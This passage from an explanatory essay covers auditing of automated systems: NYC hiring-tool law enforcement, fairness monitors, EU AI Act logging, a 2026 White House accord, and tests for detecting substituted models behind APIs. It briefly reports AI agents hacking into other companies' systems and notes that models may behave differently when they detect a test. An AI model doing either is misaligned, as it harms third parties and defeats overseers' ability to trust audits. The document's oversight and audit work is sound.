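The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of its first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached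 DCWP. According to Hoodline (2026), the department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period under review.

*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of published audits. The comparison therefore does not cover employers that published no audit. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm carries out such audits, report that DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints.

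Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that DCWP had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for it.

By late 2026, the city's enforcement agency had a larger budget, more staff and a new research division under Mayuga's successor, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale (2026). WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine seems sceptical of laws that rely on publication. In *Remarks as Prepared* (2026), a speech about pricing and wage algorithms, Levine rejected disclosure as the answer to large imbalances of power and called for clear rules set in advance. For hiring tools, such a rule could be a minimum impact ratio. Illinois has gone further than disclosure. Its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment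 decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

### Why one trace is not enough

The impact ratio is exact enough for a program to calculate, but LTL can't express it because an LTL formula is true or false of a single trace. Suppose that each application is a trace that records the applicant's sex and the tool's decision, so that a trace shows a selected man, a rejected man, a selected woman or a rejected woman. An employer that selects 20% of both sexes produces all four kinds of trace, and so does the employer in the example, which selects 20% of men and 12% of women. Any LTL formula therefore gives the same four verdicts for both employers, which differ only in how often each kind of trace occurs.

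A monitor for an LTL formula has a fixed number of states, so it can't keep exact counts as the number of applicants grows without limit, even if all the applications are joined into one long trace.

Ordinary code can count how many men and women the tool has selected, but these counts describe only the people who have applied so far. An auditor needs an estimate with a confidence interval, as in the certificates for language models, to judge how likely the tool is to select the next man or woman who applies.

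### An estimate after every decision

*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) presents monitors that calculate such estimates while a system runs. One of them compares the average credit scores of two groups of a bank's customers, using a separate estimator for each group. After each new observation, the estimator for that person's group updates its average and the confidence interval around it, and the monitor reports the difference between the two intervals. For 95% confidence overall, the permitted 5% chance of error is split equally between the estimators, so each works at 97.5%.

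A similar monitor could track the impact ratio. A standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives each group's selection rate a margin of `√(ln(80) / 2n)` after n applicants. Dividing the ends of the women's interval by the opposite ends of the men's gives an interval for the ratio. If the selection rates stay at 20% and 12%, the results are:

| Men and women observed | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
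|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 100 | 10–30% | 0–27% | 0–2.8 |
| 2,000 and 1,000 | 17–23% | 7–17% | 0.31–1.00 |
| 20,000 and 10,000 | 19–21% | 11–13% | 0.50–0.71 |

300 applicants are too few for the monitor to determine which sex the tool favours. Hoeffding's inequality gives conservative bounds, but even a standard approximate interval for a single audit of this size runs from about 0.33 to 1.09. Local Law 144 doesn't require audits to report an interval, so a ratio of 0.6 from 300 applicants looks as reliable as one from 30,000.

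The intervals in the table are valid at any one moment chosen in advance. An auditor who checks after every decision and raises an alarm the first time the interval falls below 0.8 is more likely to raise a false alarm, because each check is another chance for error. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) distinguishes this "pointwise" guarantee, which holds at a single moment, from a "uniform" one, which covers all moments at once and requires wider intervals. Its monitor's memory use doesn't grow with the number of decisions, so a large employer could run it for years.

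The guarantees also depend on how the decisions are made. The table assumes that the tool treats applicants independently and that its selection rates don't change. If the vendor updates the tool in June, an average for the whole year will combine results from two versions of the tool. The bank's monitor has to allow for scores that change over time, so it needs assumptions about how they change.

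*Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023) drops the assumption of independence and models the system as a Markov chain whose states are only partly observable. The method requires that the chain has already settled into its long-run behaviour and that someone knows roughly how quickly the influence of its past states fades. These conditions may be hard to justify for a hiring tool when the jobs, applicants and software all keep changing.

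### What continuous monitoring would have fixed

A monitor would have improved the measurements because it could show the uncertainty in each ratio and detect a change within months, before the next yearly audit. If the city required every employer to run one on its own decisions, employers could not rely on random scores or other companies' applicants, and auditors could not leave out inconvenient months. The current rules allow such omissions if auditors disclose them, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

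Monitoring would also help small groups. An auditor can omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those of indigenous groups. A monitor could instead report a very wide interval for such a group and narrow it over the years. But someone would still have to choose the right measure. A monitor that counted scores above the median would keep reporting a ratio of 1 while the employer interviewed nine men and one woman.

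Missing data are a harder problem, because a monitor can't assign an applicant to an estimator without knowing the applicant's group, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't help. If the example had 100 times as many applicants, including 5,000 of unknown sex, random error would almost disappear, but the impact ratio could still be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1. To narrow that range, employers would have to persuade more applicants to state their race and sex. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software built for Local Law 144 audits and identifies data reliability as one of the main problems.

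Monitoring would not have fixed the law's limited scope, because the 23 employers that told Wright and colleagues the law didn't apply to them would have had no reason to install a monitor. The city could close much of this gap by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the results.

Enforcement would have improved only if the monitors had sent their results to DCWP, which could then have seen low ratios without waiting for complaints. Gerchick and colleagues propose a simpler version, in which employers submit their audits to the enforcing agency and the agency publishes them all in one place. Without a duty to report, an employer that withheld a bad yearly audit could also withhold a monitor's results. A low ratio would still not violate Local Law 144 unless the city also set a minimum.

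## What an outside auditor can see and trust

An auditor needs a trace to check a rule about the order of events, whereas totals for each group of applicants are enough to calculate an impact ratio under New York City's law. New audit duties in the European Union and the United States may or may not give auditors a trace. An auditor who gets one still has to check whether it is genuine and came from the model that customers use.

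### Europe's duty to keep logs

The EU's AI Act puts strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Annex I covers products such as medical devices and lifts. *Article 12*, the Act's rule on record-keeping, will apply to the Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to the Annex I systems from 2 August 2028. Amendments in 2026 set these dates, which are later than the original ones.

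Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help people monitor the system in use and notice when it has become risky or changed substantially. Article 19 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 requires the deployer to do the same and to monitor the system. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale.

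Keeping logs for six months is enough to check that an agent pays every invoice within 30 days. It is too short to check whether an employer followed a rule to delete a rejected applicant's file within a year, because the record of the rejection may be gone before the deadline.

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't list what the log must contain. One hiring tool might record each applicant's answers, the score and the recruiter's decision, while another records only the score. A technical standard could specify the contents, but the international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was still a draft in 2025. Without common fields, an auditor has to write a new labelling function for each provider.

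The exception is remote biometric identification, such as a system that searches for faces in a crowd. Here the log must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. Article 14 of the Act forbids anyone to act on such a match, with some exceptions, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. As a formula, this is

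`G(act implies (first_confirmed and second_confirmed))`

where the last two propositions mean that each person has confirmed the match by now. The minimum log gives the auditor the two names. It doesn't have to include what each person concluded, when they did so, or when the police acted. Two names could therefore mean a proper check, or two officers who signed the form after the arrest. The algorithm for incomplete hospital records would return these missing facts as questions for a person to answer. The minimum log also omits inputs that produced no match, so an auditor couldn't use it to estimate how often the system fails to recognise someone.

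*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more broadly that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. That seems right for the rule about two confirmations. But for a rule about an agent's own actions, such as "never ship before payment", an auditor usually needs only a complete list of tool calls and results.

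Even a good log may never reach an outside auditor. The Act requires providers to give authorities access to their logs on a reasoned request, but it lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

### The White House accord

The American commitments deal with the auditor first and leave the records unspecified. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

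The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes an accord with four layers. Each company must set up internal controls to monitor its models and have an internal team make sure the controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". A committee of the company's board receives the reports.

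In early December, the six companies agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired in December could also start a month before the company has any minimum standards to audit.

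The auditor's task is unclear as well. The accord calls for an assessment of the company's controls, while the December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes an auditor hired "to monitor model safety". An auditor could assess controls largely from documents, interviews and a sample of past alerts, but monitoring requires a continuing supply of records from the models in use. The accord's clause on auditors doesn't specify which records they may see, and the phrase "as intended" leaves the company to define what its controls should achieve.

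One promise could become a formal specification. The companies are to set up controls that keep their models from hacking or from entering technical systems "in unintended ways". This was a live concern: according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. A first version of the rule could be

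```
for all system, time:
    connects(agent, system, time) implies
        authorised(agent, system, time)
```

To make this checkable, a company would have to list the permitted systems before each task and use software that the agent can't alter to record every network connection. The formula would still miss an agent that misused a system it was allowed to enter, so the company would also need rules for what the agent may do there. But if the minimum standards in January included such a list and log, the auditor could check at least part of the promise without relying on the company's opinion of what was "unintended".

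### Queries, logs, documents and internals

Vadlamani and colleagues describe the access different auditors typically get. A company's own staff can see everything. Trusted third parties, the kind of auditor the accord requires, usually get "grey-box" access, which lets them read documentation and run tests under controlled conditions. Outside researchers can only send queries.

More access doesn't simply mean a better view of the same thing. For the shop's rule against shipping before payment, each kind of access answers a different question:

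| Access | What the auditor can find out | What the auditor can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the agent handles orders that the auditor invents | What it did with real orders |
| Logs | Whether it shipped any recorded order too early | How it would handle a new kind of order |
| Documents | Which rules and tests the shop planned | Whether the agent follows them |
| Internals | How the model produces its answers and which inputs might make it fail | What the bank and the warehouse did |

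Documents can also help explain a violation. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, recommends tracking training experiments and dataset versions so that a provider can trace an unwanted output back to the data behind it.

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone can't support a serious audit. An auditor who can only send prompts has to guess which ones will cause trouble. With the weights, the auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, much as REDriver calculated which signal to change in a car's route. The auditor can also examine the model's internal states, or train it a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed absent was only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, data and the developer's own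 test results, because these can reveal what nobody tested.

Model weights are valuable and a leak can't be reversed, but Casper and colleagues argue that auditors don't need their own copy. Auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under a contract that makes them liable for leaks.

When a rule concerns actions, there is good reason to give auditors logs, because actions appear in the log and not in the weights. Some also use this to argue that auditors don't need the model's internals, but that argument is weaker. A log without violations covers only what customers have tried so far, and an auditor with the weights may find a harmful request before a customer does.

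Auditors also can't always inspect the model itself. For example, an airline that rents its chatbot's model can share its own logs but not the model's internals. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many proposed audit methods need internal states, records of the model's computation or special hardware, which hosted services don't offer. Most audits of products built on hosted models will therefore combine logs with test queries. The logs show what the model did in ordinary use, which is useful because models may behave differently when they detect a test.

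### Comparing the audited model with the one in service

Even a careful audit may examine the wrong model. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a "quantised" version, which stores each weight with fewer digits. It may also send requests to another version when demand is high. A customer who sees only text will probably not notice.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers from each. Because the answers are partly random, two sets will differ even if they come from the same model. The test therefore compares the similarity of answers within each set with the similarity between the sets:

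`distance = average within set 1 + average within set 2 − 2 × average between sets`

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they match. Suppose the trusted copy answers a question about delivery with "we ship today" and "we ship Monday", and the service answers "we deliver today" and "we deliver Monday". If each word is one position, the two answers from each source match in two positions. Answers from different sources match in 1.5 positions on average, so the distance between the two sets of answers is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

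A program can check whether that distance is large by shuffling the four answers into new sets of two and calculating the distance again. Two of the three possible divisions give a distance of 1, so a result this large would arise by chance two times out of three, and the auditor learns nothing from it. The real test used 20 to 25 prompts and about ten answers to each prompt from both sources, which is enough to detect many differences that no reader would see.

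In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which a provider offers a particular model. The endpoints were run by nine companies and all served versions of Meta's Llama, whose weights are public. Each test cost at most a dollar. An endpoint failed only if its answers matched neither the full-precision model nor a common half-precision version. Eleven of the 31 failed: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

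A failed test shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the original model's, but not why. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was, yet its answers looked like those of a Llama model with less randomness. A different setting could explain the gap just as well as a different model. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, is a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and reports that no provider saw the results before publication.

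The test also misses some substitutions. In simulations, it detected changes such as quantisation and hidden watermarks with a median success rate of 77.4%. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that it detected quantised versions less than 20% of the time in their own trials with smaller models. Trained text classifiers did no better than chance at distinguishing quantised models from the originals. Asking a model for its name doesn't help either, because a provider can instruct it to give any name.

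The largest limitation for audits of leading models is the need for a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model. An outside auditor could work without a trusted copy by saving the model's answers during the official audit and later comparing them with answers from the public service. The auditor would have to use the same settings both times, and a match would show only that the service was still consistent with whatever the company had supplied for the audit.

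### Partial substitutions and unannounced changes

A dishonest provider can make detection harder by replacing the model for only some requests. If a random share q of requests goes to a cheaper model, and D is the distance that a complete replacement would produce, the distance becomes

`q² × D`

With 10% of requests replaced, the distance is only 1% of D, so the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect it. That would still cost less than $100 at the prices Gao and colleagues paid. But a provider might notice the same 25 prompts arriving thousands of times. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises an auditor's prompts and sends only those to the advertised model. Collecting more answers doesn't help against such a provider, so the auditor has to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

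*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for partial substitution by searching for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any honest settings. Partial substitution adds such outliers, while an honest provider's settings, such as the level of randomness, tend to shift all the answers together. The test detected low rates of substitution from a small number of queries, with few false alarms about honest providers.

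The problem seems to be worse among resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that compares a model's answers with known "fingerprints", and three more deviated substantially from the official models. On questions from medical exams, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint can support but not prove a claim of substitution, and that an endpoint may change after passing the test.

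Regular checks can catch later changes to a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token. Even a small change to the weights usually shifts these numbers. The team checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks costs 14 cents, compared with $146 for the older test by Gao and colleagues. On a benchmark of small changes, the new method gave an altered model a higher difference score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the older test.

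But only 23% of the endpoints that the team could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, return these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It searches for very short prompts to which a model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes another, even with the randomness turned off, because a slight change to the model is likely to shift the balance between the two answers. The study searched 93 endpoints for such prompts and then tracked the suitable endpoints for 23 days.

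These methods can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or a rewritten system prompt (the provider's standing instructions to the model). They still help an auditor who has certified a failure rate for one version of a product, because an alarm is a reason to repeat the certification.

### Attesting which model and which test ran

An auditor can ask the provider to prove which model it ran, instead of inferring this from the answers. Cryptographic methods can prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights, but they have been very slow. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier. *IMMACULATE* (2026) tries to make proofs practical for language models, partly because a provider can charge for more tokens than it processed, which leaves no sign in the text.

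Secure hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use it in *Attestable Audits* to run a test for two parties that don't trust each other. In outline:

1. The company supplies the model, and the auditor supplies the test questions and the program that runs them.
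2. The protected environment calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if even one digit of the original changes.
3. It runs the test and records the score.
4. The hardware signs the hashes and the score with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
5. Anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key.

The test runs in a protected environment that hides the model's weights from the auditor and the questions from the company, so the company can't train the model to answer them. If the public service also runs in a protected environment, customers can check that its model has the same hash as the one that passed. A prototype has run common benchmarks on Llama 3.1.

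The same method could protect a formal audit. A hash of the specification, the labelling function and the monitor would show that the auditor ran the agreed rules. If the labeller is an LLM, the hash would also have to cover its weights and prompt, because changing either could reverse the verdict.

An attestation proves which files the computer used, but not that the test was good or that the formula matched the law. It also covers only what is inside the protected environment. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which X users got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update. A hash of the weights would have been the same before and after each change.

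Security also depends on the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly broken protected environments, especially when they could physically tamper with the machine, as a provider that runs its own data centre can. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware promising but stress that providers have to adopt it, and a provider that secretly serves a cheaper model has no reason to. An accord or a law could make secure hardware a condition of the audit.

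### Logs that expose later changes

An attested model doesn't guarantee an accurate log. If the shop's agent shipped a kettle before the customer paid, and the shop later swapped the two log entries so that the payment came first, the monitor would report that the agent followed the rule.

A hash chain can expose this. Each log entry gets a hash calculated from its own contents and the hash before it:

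`hash_t = H(hash_(t−1), entry_t)`

If the shop swaps entries 2 and 3, both of their hashes change, and so does every later one. The shop could recalculate the whole chain to hide the swap, so it has to regularly give someone else the latest hash, for example by sending it to the auditor every evening. The auditor learns nothing about customers from the hash. When the audit starts, the auditor recalculates the chain from the full log and compares the results with the saved hashes. If the shop changed an entry after sending a hash that covers it, the hashes won't match.

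Adding a hash chain to a log takes little work, but Article 12 doesn't require it. The chain protects only what the software recorded, so it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded or an entry that was false from the start. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about oversight of models in use more generally. Of 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement, 15 already rely on technology in commercial use, but when Ansari assessed them against different kinds of adversary, they proved ready only if the deployer cooperates. None was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

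For many business rules, an auditor can reduce this dependence by getting records from someone else. The bank records when each payment cleared, and the courier records when it collected each parcel. If the courier collected 212 parcels on a day for which the shop's log shows 209 shipments, at least three shipments are missing from the log. The auditor can even use the bank's and courier's records alone to check whether the shop shipped any order before payment, provided that both include the order number and their clocks agree.
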